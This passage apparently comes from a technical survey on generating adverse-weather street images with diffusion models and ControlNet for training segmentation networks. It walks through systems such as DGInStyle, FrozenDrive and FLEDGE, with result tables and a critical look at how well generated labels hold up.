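If a pixel has the value 0.5, its noise is 1 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network predicts a noise of 0.9, the estimate of the clean pixel is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.575. Heavy noise hides almost all of the picture, so the network can predict the noise well only if it has learned what pictures with that caption usually look like.

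Generation starts from pure noise and runs the process backwards. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the sampler uses that prediction to estimate the clean image, mixes the estimate with slightly less noise than before and repeats. The early steps determine the rough layout, and the later ones add outlines and texture. Generation typically takes 25 to 50 steps.

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image. An autoencoder turns 512 × 512 pixels into a grid of 64 × 64 cells, and its decoder turns the finished grid back into an image. This saves a lot of computation, but each cell represents a block of 8 × 8 pixels, and a distant traffic sign may be smaller than that.

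The caption often has too weak an effect on its own. Classifier-free guidance strengthens it by making two predictions at every step, one with the caption and one with an empty caption $\varnothing$, and exaggerating the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\bigr].$$

If the model predicts 0.3 for some value with the caption and 0.2 without it, a guidance scale $s$ of 8 gives 0.2 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.0. A scale of 1 leaves the captioned prediction unchanged. Higher scales produce images that match the caption closely but vary less and tend to look exaggerated. *AtteConDA* (Noguchi, 2026) uses a scale of 7.5 for road scenes, and Loiseau and colleagues use 8.

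### ControlNet: layout from the map, weather from the words

A caption can specify a street with three cars but not the class of every pixel. ControlNet adds that control without altering the pretrained model. It is a trainable copy of the denoising network's first half, the encoder, that takes the label map as an extra input. Its outputs feed into the original network through convolutions whose weights start at zero, so the combined model behaves exactly like the original when training begins. Engineers then train the copy on photographs with their label maps and captions, using the same noise-prediction loss. The label map makes it easier to predict the image beneath the noise, so the copy learns to make the image's layout follow the map's class regions.

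The original network stays frozen, so it should retain what it learned about night and snow. After training, the engineer can keep the label map and change only the caption.

Loiseau and colleagues used a ControlNet to generate test images, but the same method would work for training images. They trained the ControlNet on the Cityscapes training set, with automatically generated captions, for 2,100 steps of 256 images each, or about 180 passes through the data. To make a night image, they took a label map from the validation set, cropped it to a square and shrank it to 512 × 512 pixels. They shrank it by copying the nearest pixel, because averaging class numbers 11 and 13 would give class 12, which may be unrelated to either. They then added "in night" to the end of the matching photograph's caption. The model turned pure noise into a night street in 25 steps, which took about four seconds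 on an ordinary graphics card. The original label map served as the image's label.

At that speed, generating a night version of every Cityscapes training image would take about 3.3 hours, as long as ACDC's annotators spent on a single photograph.

The same method works for other places. Adding "in india" to the end of the caption changes the look of the buildings, surfaces and vehicles. However, the label map still comes from a street in Germany or a neighbouring country, so the image keeps that street's traffic layout and cannot include the extra classes that a real Indian road might need.

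Loiseau and colleagues also compared the generated images with ACDC's real night photographs. The FID was 180.2 for the generated images, 236.5 for unaltered Cityscapes photographs and 254.2 for images from a GAN, although the GAN had been trained on real bad-weather images. Even the best value is high, which they attribute to differences in street layout between the two datasets.

The map and the caption can conflict. When Loiseau and colleagues moved to SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, they had to lower the influence of ControlNet to 0.65 and raise the guidance scale to 10 to get images that matched both. The map may still label a strip as sidewalk after the generator has covered it with snow. ACDC's annotators also labelled surfaces hidden under snow, but they marked ambiguous pixels separately, and the generated images have no such marks.

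### New image or edited photograph

The other method starts from a real photograph. The engineer adds an intermediate level of noise, and the model removes it using a caption that describes the new weather or lighting. A little noise preserves the streets and cars but also the daylight shadows. More noise can produce a convincing night scene, but the model can also change more of the original scene.

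In crowded streets, editing often failed to preserve the labels, although it might be expected to preserve them better than generation from a map. *Generalization by Adaptation* (2023), which uses edited images in place of the unseen target conditions to adapt a segmentation network, reports that pedestrians and cars could disappear and that pixels could change class. The remedy was to constrain the edit with depth or with a ControlNet, which can take edges, depth or predicted labels from the photograph.

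Generating images from a label map gives more variety, since each new starting noise produces a different street with the same layout. It also leaves everything the map omits to chance. Cityscapes labels lane markings as road, so a generator can move or drop them without making the segmentation label wrong, but the resulting image would be useless for training a lane detector. Editing a photograph keeps more of these details, but the camera, buildings and parked cars always stay the same. Several recent systems combine the two approaches by discarding the photograph's pixels and extracting its depth or edges as extra inputs.

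### Keeping the training set's look out of the images

ControlNet does not fully preserve a diffusion model's ability to depict other conditions. In *DGInStyle*, Jia, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) trained it on 24,966 labelled frames from *Grand Theft Auto V* and found that it also picked up the look of the game. Images for every prompt drifted towards that look, which defeats the purpose of generating varied weather.

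Their solution, Style Swap, has three steps. They first fine-tune Stable Diffusion on the game's frames so that it learns their look. They then train ControlNet on top of the fine-tuned model. Because that model already produces the game's colours and textures, ControlNet mainly has to learn layout. To generate images, they put the original Stable Diffusion back and keep the trained ControlNet.

At normal resolution, the model failed to draw recognisable small objects such as distant cars and poles. DGInStyle therefore generates every image twice. The second time, it doubles the width and height and works in overlapping tiles, averaging their results. Tiles are too small to show a whole building or bus, so the second pass copies large regions from the first and redraws only the rest. DGInStyle then shrinks the finished image to the original size.

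The label maps also come from the game, and Jia and colleagues favour those that contain rare classes. They pick class $c$ with probability proportional to $e^{(1-f_c)/0.01}$, where $f_c$ is its frequency. A class with a frequency of 0.1 percent is about 2.5 times as likely to be picked as one at 1 percent, and a class at 30 percent is almost never picked.

The training set combined 6,000 game frames with 6,000 generated images, half of them made with prompts for fog, rain, snow, overcast skies or night. All test images were real. Each table cell gives the mIoU without and with generated images. Colour augmentation is a hand-written method, DAFormer and HRDA are stronger training methods, and Dark Zurich is a set of night photographs. The average also includes ordinary street datasets.

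| Labelled source images | Training method | ACDC | Dark Zurich | Average of all test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Colour augmentation | 36.1 → 38.9 | 16.4 → 20.9 | 38.7 → 42.0 |
| Game | DAFormer | 38.3 → 44.0 | 17.5 → 25.6 | 42.2 → 46.5 |
| Game | HRDA | 44.0 → 46.1 | 21.0 → 25.5 | 46.5 → 49.0 |
| Cityscapes | Colour augmentation | 52.4 → 55.2 | 23.0 → 26.8 | 47.2 → 49.3 |
| Cityscapes | DAFormer | 55.2 → 57.7 | 28.3 → 28.6 | 49.8 → 51.3 |
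| Cityscapes | HRDA | 59.7 → 61.0 | 31.1 → 32.6 | 54.4 → 55.1 |

This is better evidence of transfer than the algorithmic rain and fog used to test Robusta, because cameras recorded the bad weather. The gains are consistent on both adverse test sets, but they shrink when the network is already trained on real photographs or with a stronger method. With HRDA and Cityscapes, the average gain is only 0.7 points. Real photographs helped far more than generated weather. HRDA trained on Cityscapes alone scored 59.7 on ACDC, nearly 14 points more than HRDA trained on game frames and generated images together.

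Most of the benefit depends on Style Swap. Without it, DAFormer's average fell from 46.5 to 43.1, less than a point above the score with no generated images. Dropping the second, high-resolution pass lowered the score by 1.3 points. The complete system made strong gains on poles, traffic lights and traffic signs, the classes this pass was meant to improve.

### Choosing which conditions to generate

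Fleet data contain real photographs of many conditions, but in very unequal numbers. According to Goel and colleagues, about 65 percent of the images in Waymo's driving dataset show sunny days and under 0.1 percent show rainy nights. In BDD100K, also called DeepDrive, the shares are 70 percent and under 0.01 percent.

SynDiff-AD first sorts the images into nine groups, combining clear, cloudy or rainy weather with day, night or twilight. CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same vector space, assigns each image to the group whose description lies closest. SynDiff-AD then picks a random image, takes its label map and draws a target group at random from the other eight.

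The draw does not account for how rare a group is. A group with a share $p$ of the original images receives about $(1-p)/8$ of the generated ones. Sunny days on Waymo would get 4.4 percent, while rainy nights, like any other small group, would get 12.5 percent. In the experiments, Goel and colleagues spread about 36,000 generated Waymo images evenly over all groups, or roughly 4,000 each. This corrects the imbalance, since 4,000 extra images matter far more to a group that had almost none, but it does not target the conditions where the network performs worst.

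To build the prompt, SynDiff-AD instructs LLaVA, a vision-language model, to describe the objects in the photograph and how they are arranged, but to leave out weather and time of day. It then appends a line such as "Image taken in cloudy weather at night time". When Goel and colleagues left out the descriptions, some generated images had misshapen cars and no lane markers.

In tests of three segmentation networks on real photographs, generated images alone raised the mIoU on Waymo by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Adding colour augmentation increased the gains to 0.8–2.3 points. On DeepDrive, generated images alone changed the mIoU by −0.4 to +0.9 points.

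The results for single conditions are less stable. For Mask2Former, the network with the best overall score, generated images alone helped in seven of the nine Waymo groups, including a rise from 37.2 to 42.2 on rainy twilight. On DeepDrive they lowered scores in eight of the nine groups and left the ninth unchanged. When colour augmentation was added, six of the DeepDrive groups improved and three got worse. Clear nights rose from 53.4 to 64.1, while cloudy twilight fell from 48.1 to 37.7. Swings of ten points in both directions suggest that some groups contain very few test images. The rise from 31.4 to 48.7 on DeepDrive's rainy nights is particularly hard to trust because such images are rare in the dataset.

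Goel and colleagues also trained two driving models with generated images, and the models' driving scores rose from 21.6 to 34.4 and from 28.6 to 35.9. Both training and testing took place in the CARLA simulator, so these gains are not evidence of transfer to real roads.

### Several conditions at once

A label map leaves out distance, contours and markings, so Noguchi's AtteConDA also gives the generator a depth map and an edge map. It extracts all three maps from each photograph, and the prompt then changes the weather and the time of day.

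The edge, depth and label maps given to the model can conflict. For a distant tree, the edge map has a tangle of fine lines, the depth map has a smooth patch, and the label map has a solid block of vegetation. If the model simply combines their effects, they can partly cancel each other or distort the result. Noguchi shows examples in which a distant road breaks into something like a staircase.

AtteConDA therefore selects one input at each position of a 64 × 64 grid. A small attention network scores the three, taking the prompt and the noise level into account, and passes on only the features of the winner. Choosing a maximum normally blocks training, because small changes in the scores leave the choice unchanged and the gradient is zero. Noguchi gets around this with a weight

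$$w = \mathrm{stopgrad}(y - \pi) + \pi,$$

where $\pi$ is the softmax of the scores and $y$ is 1 for the winner and 0 for the others. If the scores give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weights used to make the image are 1, 0 and 0. During training, the bracket counts as a constant, so the gradient flows through the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Noguchi trained the system on 146,809 driving images and tested it on 3,048 photographs from Waymo. To check what the change of weather preserves, Noguchi ran the same set of networks on each photograph and its generated version and compared the results.

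| Measure | DGInStyle | Three inputs, no selection | Three inputs with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of class labels (mIoU, higher is better) | 37.2 | 31.2 | 33.1 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| Edge error (lower is better) | 0.092 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| Traffic objects preserved (F1, higher is better) | 0.079 | 0.089 | 0.107 |
| Distance from real images (CLIP-CMMD, lower is better) | 0.271 | 0.174 | 0.179 |

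Selection improves all four measures of structure, most clearly depth. DGInStyle still follows the class labels best, which matters most for segmentation. Its images are further from the real ones than AtteConDA's, but the two models also had different training data. DGInStyle learned layout from a video game, while AtteConDA trained mostly on real driving photographs. The table therefore does not isolate the effect of the extra inputs.

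All three systems have very low F1 values. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. Here it measures how well the objects a detector finds in the generated image match the original objects. A value of about 0.1 means that most traffic objects have vanished, moved or become unrecognisable to the detector, though some of the mismatch may arise because the detector works less well in rain and darkness. Noguchi describes a steady rise in F1 during training, but the reported value falls from 0.137 after 30,000 steps to 0.089 after 60,000. No one has yet shown that the images help when used to train a perception network. Noguchi did not try this and names it as the main open test.

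### Six cameras and video

Many driving systems combine several cameras and compare successive frames. If a single-image generator ran separately for each of six cameras, the six night scenes would not match, and a lorry could change colour as it passed from one camera to the next. Most multi-camera generators solve this with extra attention layers, which are trained on driving data, often together with parts of the original model.

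Jeong and colleagues found that this training makes the model worse at generating rare weather. They used nuScenes, a six-camera dataset with scenes at night and in rain but none in snow. When they added trainable layers to Stable Diffusion and prompted it for heavy snow, the images were consistent across cameras but showed little snow.

FrozenDrive leaves all the original weights unchanged. It feeds the existing attention layers the patches of all six images together, so the right edge of one view can draw on the left edge of the next. It also feeds them the previous frame's patches, which keeps the video steady. A ControlNet sets the layout from a road map, three-dimensional boxes around the objects, depth, the camera's number and the car's movement since the last frame.

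To measure the benefit, Jeong and colleagues trained SparseDrive, a model that detects objects, maps lanes and plans a path. They trained the baseline only on nuScenes samples with normal conditions. They trained the other versions further on data in which night or rain images, with the original annotations, replaced some of the normal ones (about 15 percent for night and 26 percent for rain). The tests used 12 real night scenes and 12 real rain scenes. Detection and mapping scores are mean average precision, which is higher when the model finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Planning error is the average distance in metres between the planned and actual paths over three seconds.

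| Source of the added images | Night: detection | Night: mapping | Night: planning error | Rain: detection | Rain: mapping | Rain: planning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 6.0 | 1.40 | 31.6 | 24.8 | 0.75 |
| Hand-written filters | 7.4 | 6.5 | 1.24 | 30.8 | 25.2 | 0.76 |
| DriveArena | 8.9 | 7.0 | 1.09 | 33.5 | 29.1 | 0.71 |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 12.7 | 11.7 | 1.11 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 0.73 |
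| FrozenDrive | 18.2 | 21.0 | 0.93 | 35.2 | 31.4 | 0.58 |

FrozenDrive's images nearly tripled the detection score at night, to 18.2. The baseline appears to have had 20 fewer rounds of perception training than the others, which could inflate the gains. But the version with hand-written filters had the same extra rounds and reached only 7.4, so more training alone can hardly explain the rise. FrozenDrive's developers ran the comparison themselves, on only 12 scenes per condition.

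The experiment is also weaker evidence about unseen conditions than the paper's "zero-shot" label suggests. Jeong and colleagues count night and rain as seen conditions because the generators' training data include them; only SparseDrive was trained without them. A developer in that position would already have real night images and could train on them. The nuScenes training set has 2,863 real night samples, but the comparison has no version trained on these, so it is unclear how much of their benefit the generated images provide. Snow would have been the real test of an unseen condition, but the only result for it is a CLIP score, which measures how well the images match descriptions of snow. FrozenDrive scored 0.251, compared with 0.228 for DriveArena, 0.218 for MagicDrive-V2 and 0.271 for real snow photographs.

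Smooth video does not guarantee good training data. The usual measure of video quality, the Fréchet Video Distance, extends FID to video, and lower values are better. FrozenDrive has a distance of 136.8, compared with 81.6 for MagicDrive-V2, which builds on a video diffusion model, and 22.6 for DiST-4D, another video generator. Yet a detector trained on real images scored higher on FrozenDrive's scenes (21.9) than on DiST-4D's (15.6) or MagicDrive-V2's (15.2). For a perception module that analyses each moment, a recognisable cyclist in the right place probably matters more than smooth motion.

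### Typical errors in generated scenes

Rare and thin objects are affected most. On real nuScenes images, the same detector had an average precision of 56.9 for cars, 36.1 for bicycles and 38.8 for motorcycles. On FrozenDrive's versions of the scenes, it had 38.6 for cars but only 9.2 for bicycles and 10.0 for motorcycles. For construction vehicles, it fell from 11.4 to 0.7. Jeong and colleagues had already increased the weight of rare classes in the loss. Without that change, bicycles scored 1.9 and motorcycles 0.4. Bicycles are about 2 percent as common as cars in the training data, so ControlNet has few examples for learning to turn a box into a bicycle. This is a serious weakness in safety-critical training data because riders are among the road users for whom a missed detection has the worst consequences.

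Generators can also add or alter objects in a scene. In Noguchi's examples, a version of AtteConDA trained without pretrained control weights turned the car in front to face the other way and added buildings, trees and distant traffic lights. That version still had the better edge score, because sharp outlines can match well on average even when the scene is wrong. In the same paper, DGInStyle added vegetation that was not in the photograph. *IELDG* (2025) describes such structural and semantic errors as a source of noise and bias in segmentation training, and proposes adding layers to the diffusion model to reduce them.

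If the generator leaves out a pedestrian marked on the map, the network learns to label some bare asphalt as a person, which could cause needless braking. If the generator adds a pedestrian where the map shows road, the network learns to label people as road. Developers can reduce both errors by filtering or relabeling the images before training.

Generated weather can look right and still be physically wrong. Real fog thickens with distance, and headlights brighten the wet road in front of them. The noise-prediction loss doesn't enforce either effect, and a plain label map lacks the distances needed to calculate the fog. The model reproduces whatever usually accompanies the word "fog" or "night" in captioned pictures, many of which are presumably dramatic. Consistent with this, the CLIP scores in the FrozenDrive paper show that all three generators matched descriptions of night better than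 real night photographs did, with scores from 0.271 to 0.275 compared with 0.266. The same was true of rain. The higher scores suggest that the generated images show the typical features of night more strongly than most real night scenes do. A dull street with one dim lamp may be harder for a perception module, and a prompt for night is less likely to produce it.

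## Keeping labels correct when the image is generated

When a generator draws an image to fit a label map, any mistake in the image makes the label wrong. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Data Effective in Image Segmentation*, show ControlNet drawing road where the map had sidewalk. *IELDG* shows vegetation drawn as a fence. Kalšan, Zavadski and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Low-Effort Training Data Generation for Urban Semantic Segmentation*, found that their generator had drawn a train as a bus and a bus as a van. Generators can also leave out an object or draw its edge a few pixels off.

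### Why thin and rare classes suffer most

The usual training loss for a pixel is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. If the label map marks a pole where the generator has drawn only sky, a good network gives "pole" a probability of perhaps 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. A correctly labelled pixel with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1, so one wrong pixel adds as much to the total as about 44 correct ones and pushes the network towards predicting poles in empty sky.

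Small shifts reduce the overlap between object and label most when the object is thin. If the generator draws a pole four pixels wide two pixels too far left, the pole and its label share two of the six pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.33. The same shift on a car 100 pixels wide leaves an IoU of 0.96. *Align and Segment* (2026) demonstrates the effect on satellite images with deliberately displaced building labels. The displaced labels still overlapped the true ones well in Las Vegas, where the buildings are large, but overlapped little or not at all in cities with smaller buildings.

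Badly drawn objects do more harm in rare classes, which have few correct examples to outweigh them. Fifty hardly matter among 10,000 cars, but they are a quarter of the examples in a class with only 200 trains. Generators also tend to draw rare classes worse, as FrozenDrive did with bicycles.

### Relabelling the finished image

One remedy is to use the label map only to generate the image, then have a trained segmentation network label the result. Kalšan and colleagues' system, FLEDGE, takes this approach. It turns label maps from a simulated dataset into images that look like a chosen real dataset, such as Cityscapes. It needs only photographs from the real dataset, without human labels.

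A segmentation network, the labeller, first predicts pseudo-labels for those photographs. Kalšan and colleagues then fine-tune Stable Diffusion in two stages. In the first, the model trains on the photographs with automatic captions and learns the look of the target streets. In the second, it also receives the pseudo-labels as extra input channels alongside the noisy image, and learns to follow a layout. Skipping the first stage lowered the final segmentation score by 0.9 to 1.9 points, and using a separate control network instead of extra channels lowered it by 2.2 to 2.4 points.

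Pseudo-labels contain errors, and a generator that learned to follow them exactly would reproduce those errors. FLEDGE therefore sometimes replaces the label map with an eroded version, which trims the uncertain edges of each region by a margin that grows with the region's size. In 20 percent of cases, it replaces the label map with an estimated depth map, which shows the same layout in a different form. Both replacements should make the generator less dependent on one style of map, but the ablations test neither.

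Once trained, the generator makes up to ten images from each simulated map. The labeller labels every image, and FLEDGE ranks them by an object-consistency score. For each connected region of the original map, such as one car, it finds the class that the labeller predicts most often inside the outline. It accepts the region if that class fills at least 70 percent of it. The score is the share of accepted regions in each class, averaged over the classes $C$ in the map:

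$$\mathrm{score} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{\text{accepted regions of class } c}{\text{all regions of class } c}.$$

If FLEDGE accepts three of four cars, one of two people and the single road region, the score is (0.75 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.75. Because the score is an average over classes, a missing person lowers it by the same amount however many cars the image contains.

However, the published formula accepts a region that any one class dominates, even if the map has a different class there. If the generator leaves out a pole and fills its outline with asphalt, the region passes and is relabelled "road". That label is correct for the image, so the network does not learn an error, but the training set can lose poles and other thin objects this way.

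### How much the new labels help

Kalšan and colleagues trained SegFormer on generated images alone and tested it on real ones. They took 3,018 frames from VEIS, a simulated dataset that one person built in a day. UrbanSyn is a highly realistic simulated dataset. The competing methods translate the simulated images into the target style, mostly with GANs. For Cityscapes, FLEDGE made three images from each map. All figures are mIoU.

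| Training images | Cityscapes, from VEIS | Cityscapes, from UrbanSyn | ACDC, from VEIS | ACDC, from UrbanSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated frames, unchanged | 34.5 | 61.7 | 18.5 | 34.0 |
| Best competing method | 66.4 | 71.0 | 48.5 | 49.8 |
| FLEDGE | 74.4 | 73.0 | 50.3 | 50.4 |

FLEDGE's lead on ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow is small and depends on the segmentation network. With DeepLabv3+, FLEDGE scored 34.3 and 34.6 on ACDC, below an older GAN's 36.4 and 36.1. This is also not a test of unseen weather, because Kalšan and colleagues had fine-tuned the generator on ACDC's 1,600 training photographs.

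Relabelling made a far larger difference than the choice among the better methods. The next table shows the Cityscapes score with the original simulated labels and with pseudo-labels, using one image per map. CycleGAN is one of the competing methods.

| Method | VEIS | *Grand Theft Auto V* | UrbanSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 44.9 → 65.6 | 53.0 → 67.9 | 66.2 → 71.0 |
| FLEDGE | 59.2 → 72.8 | 52.6 → 70.1 | 66.4 → 72.9 |

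Pseudo-labels beat the original labels for all six methods and all five simulated datasets that Kalšan and colleagues compared. CycleGAN's results suggest a cause other than generators misdrawing the map. CycleGAN mainly changes colours and small textures and leaves objects where they were, so the original labels should still fit. Yet it gained nearly 21 points from relabelling on VEIS, more than FLEDGE did.

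This is partly because datasets define classes differently. Pickup trucks are labelled as trucks in the data from *Grand Theft Auto V* but as cars in Synscapes, another simulated dataset. The labeller applies one convention to everything. It was also trained on real Cityscapes photographs, and the new network learns some of what it learned from them through its labels.

### Testing the low-effort claim

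Kalšan and colleagues conclude that a dataset made in a day can replace one that took months. They compare the 74.4 that FLEDGE scored using VEIS with the 71.0 that the best competitors scored using UrbanSyn. But VEIS lacks walls and fences, which are difficult classes, so the 74.4 averages 17 classes and the 71.0 averages 19. On the same 17 classes, the per-class results give the best competitor about 74.0, which reduces FLEDGE's lead from 3.4 points to 0.4. FLEDGE also scores higher on those classes using UrbanSyn (75.7) than using VEIS (74.4).

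The labeller is a more serious problem for the claim. It was trained on about 57,500 labelled simulated images from *Grand Theft Auto V*, Synscapes and UrbanSyn, along with unlabelled photographs from the target dataset. The expensive datasets therefore contributed to every FLEDGE result, including the one from VEIS. The one-day dataset supplied street layouts, but much of the knowledge of how to label them came from the labeller's training data. A proper test would use a labeller trained only on VEIS.

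The labeller also scored 75.9 on Cityscapes, higher than any network trained only on FLEDGE's images, so a developer who only wanted a good Cityscapes network could have used the labeller itself. The generated images do seem to help, because the labeller's score rose to 76.5 when Kalšan and colleagues retrained it with FLEDGE's version of UrbanSyn included.

Low-effort layouts can limit what the generator produces. The only buses and trucks in SHIFT, another simulated dataset, are minibuses and light trucks. The generator can give a minibus outline a realistic surface but cannot turn it into a city bus, and SegFormer scored 70.2 on buses when trained with images made from SHIFT, compared with 80.7 when trained with images made from VEIS.

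### Keeping the best candidates

Ranking contributed much less to FLEDGE than relabelling did. When Kalšan and colleagues kept three of the ten images at random instead of the three with the highest scores, the results changed by half a point at most. On the five simulated datasets, ranking changed the results by −0.1 to +0.4 points.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Detail Allocation for Synthetic Segmentation Data*, found that the choice of generated images can matter a great deal, but agreement with the label map is a poor way to choose them. They generated six versions of each Cityscapes photograph, rejected those in which a class had visibly lost support, and kept the original labels. They then trained the same network on different selections for the same number of steps.

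| Training images | ACDC | Dark Zurich | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 46.0 | 21.9 | 72.7 |
| Real and all candidates | 42.0 | 19.7 | 73.4 |
| Real and up to two per photograph, at random | 42.1 | 19.6 | 73.3 |
| Real and up to two, by label agreement | 42.8 | 20.1 | 73.1 |
| Real and up to two, by detail score | 46.3 | 22.2 | 72.9 |
| Detail score and local repair | 48.9 | 23.5 | 75.1 |

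The unselected images lowered the result by four points in real bad weather while slightly improving it in clear weather. A developer who tested only on Cityscapes would have missed the drop.

The detail score compares each image with a blurred copy. A small classifier, trained on real images, estimates how strongly each location supports each class before and after blurring, and the difference measures what the fine detail contributes. An image scores well if the detail that suggests "pole" lies where the map has poles, and badly if that detail lies in the background, even when a segmentation network would label the image correctly.

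Selection alone only recovered the performance lost to the poor images. The gain over real images came from repair, in which the generator redraws the region that lowers the score most and keeps the new version if the score improves. The full method reached 48.9 on ACDC, compared with 47.7 when the generator redrew a random region of similar size and 46.9 when the same images were added unrepaired. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

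Other systems correct errors before the image is finished. *ReCon* (2025) compares the objects in a partly generated image with the requested boxes and disturbs only the regions that do not match, so that the remaining denoising steps redraw them. It is designed for object detection, where a cyclist has to be inside a box but does not need an exact outline. IELDG changes how the generator is trained. It adds layers with filters that respond to abrupt changes between neighbouring values. These layers exaggerate defects so that the generator learns to avoid them.

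### Training harder on uncertain boundaries

A different approach accepts the errors and changes how the segmentation network learns from them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Perfect Data?*, use images from DGInStyle with their original labels and give extra weight to object boundaries, where the labels are least reliable. Their method, FLEX-Seg, marks a band around every edge in the label map and multiplies the loss of each pixel in it by

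$$w = 1 + 3\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{H-\mu}{s}\right).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the network's prediction, which is high when the prediction is uncertain, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entropy over the boundary pixels in the batch. A boundary pixel with mean entropy gets a weight of 2.5, and one with entropy a standard deviation above the mean gets 3.2. Pixels inside objects keep a weight of 1.

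FLEX-Seg also keeps a prototype, or typical feature vector, for the edges of each class at three widths. An added loss pulls every boundary pixel towards the prototype of its own class, which is meant to give the edge of a car in fog similar features to the edge of a car in sunshine. FLEX-Seg also records the loss for each training image and chooses difficult images more often as training progresses.

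The ablations with the DAFormer training method give the average mIoU on two adverse-condition test sets, ACDC and Dark Zurich, and on three ordinary ones.

| Parts used | Adverse | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.81 | 54.25 |
| Boundary weights | 35.05 | 55.33 |
| Prototypes | 36.33 | 55.26 |
| Boundary weights and prototypes | 36.15 | 56.07 |
| All three | 38.04 | 55.61 |

The boundary weights alone added only 0.24 points in adverse conditions, and combining them with the prototypes lowered the score slightly. They helped by about a point on ordinary images. The largest gain in adverse conditions, 1.89 points, came from choosing difficult images more often, which isn't specifically related to misaligned labels.

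Some of the total gain also appears to come from more data. FLEX-Seg used 10,000 generated images, while the baseline scores match those Jia and colleagues published for 6,000. With 6,000 images, FLEX-Seg scored 36.95 on the adverse sets, so its advantage with equal amounts of data is about 2.1 points instead of 3.2.

With HRDA, a stronger baseline, the complete method improved results on real bad-weather images. The score rose from 46.1 to 48.5 on ACDC and from 25.5 to 28.2 on Dark Zurich, though Dark Zurich has only 50 test images. The score fell from 62.5 to 61.7 on Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide collection of street photographs.

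It is unclear why emphasising doubtful labels should help. One possible reason is that the extra weight also applies to the 6,000 training frames from *Grand Theft Auto V*, whose labels are exact at the boundaries. Shifts in different directions may also partly cancel out over thousands of images. Kim and colleagues report that ignoring or down-weighting the boundaries instead led to incomplete objects and blurred edges, but they show only example pictures and give no scores.

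### Ignoring pixels with a high loss

Filtering removes pixels with doubtful labels from the training loss. *FreeMask* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) runs a segmentation network trained on real images over the generated ones and computes each pixel's loss against the label map. It then ignores any pixel whose loss is more than 1.25 times the average for its class.

The threshold has to depend on the class because some classes are harder than others. If road pixels have an average loss of 0.1, the filter drops those where the network's probability for "road" is below 0.88. If pole pixels have an average loss of 1.2, it drops only those where the probability for "pole" is below 0.22. A single strict threshold would delete most of the poles, including the well-drawn ones.

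Yang and colleagues tested the filter on ADE20K, a collection of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes, so the results may not apply directly to road images. SegFormer scored 48.5 with real images, 48.2 with unfiltered generated images added and 49.9 with filtered ones. Generating more images from difficult label maps raised the score to 50.6. Doubling the training on real images alone gave only 48.6, so longer training does not explain the improvement.

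Yang and colleagues' own illustrations show that the filter removes the generator's failures but also object boundaries and small or rare objects, which matters for safety. A high loss can mean that the generator produced the wrong thing, or that it produced the right thing in a form the filtering network has not learned to recognise, and data is generated in order to supply images of the second kind.

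*PathoPainter* (2025), a system that generates microscope images of tumours, ignores every generated tumour pixel that a network trained on real images does not classify as tumour. This protects the new network, which is trained on the generated images, from badly drawn tumours, but also prevents it from learning about any tumour that the first network would miss.

A partial remedy is to measure how difficult each class is on real photographs. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) first rejects whole images that do not match their text description, then compares pixel losses on the remaining generated images with those on real ones. This keeps a batch of poor generated images from raising the filter's threshold. The filter still depends on what the network trained on real images can recognise.

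### Inherited blind spots

Relabelling has the same weakness. If the labeller misses dark pedestrians, it labels them as road, and the new network learns to do the same. A network that trains on its own predictions can also reinforce its errors, which is known as confirmation bias.

Zhang and colleagues try to limit this bias with SENSE, a system that labels many pixels together by treating labelling as an optimal transport problem. Giving a pixel a class of probability $p$ carries a penalty of $-\log p$. Among the assignments that give every class an equal share of pixels, the solver looks for the one with the lowest total penalty. Suppose the network gives one pixel probabilities of 0.6 for road and 0.4 for pole, and a second pixel 0.9 and 0.1. Labelled separately, both become road. With equal shares, the first becomes pole and the second road, because the total penalty is 1.02, compared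 with 2.81 for the reverse. This favours rare classes, but real streets contain far more road than pole, and strict quotas would label pixels as pole where there are no poles. SENSE therefore softens the assignment and ignores pixels on which the network has low confidence.

FLEDGE's results on ACDC appear to include an error inherited from the labeller. SegFormer scored 26.3 on sidewalks when trained on unchanged UrbanSyn frames with their original labels, but only 1.9 to 4.3 after translation and relabelling with any of the six methods. The methods' images differ widely, so the likeliest common cause is the labeller, which may have given most sidewalks another class. The drop isn't visible in the average over all classes, which rose from 34.0 to 50.4 with FLEDGE, and Kalšan and colleagues do not discuss it. With VEIS as the source instead of UrbanSyn, FLEDGE reached 19.3 on sidewalks, so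 the labeller may not be the whole explanation. If the labeller did mark sidewalks as road, the new network would have learned to treat them as drivable.

Automatic consistency checks are unlikely to find such errors. *S3OD* (2025), a system for outlining the most prominent object in a picture, runs a network on each generated image and its mirror image and discards the sample if the two predictions have an IoU below 0.8. If the network overlooks the same object in both images, the predictions can still agree and the sample passes. The mirror test, checks of the mask's shape and a review by a vision-language model together removed 6.8 percent of the samples.

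People can notice errors that the labeller and the filter share. Kalšan and colleagues found the swapped buses and trains by looking at the images, and they see being able to inspect images as an advantage over methods that adapt a network without producing any. Checking a few dozen relabelled snow scenes would probably also have revealed the missing sidewalks.

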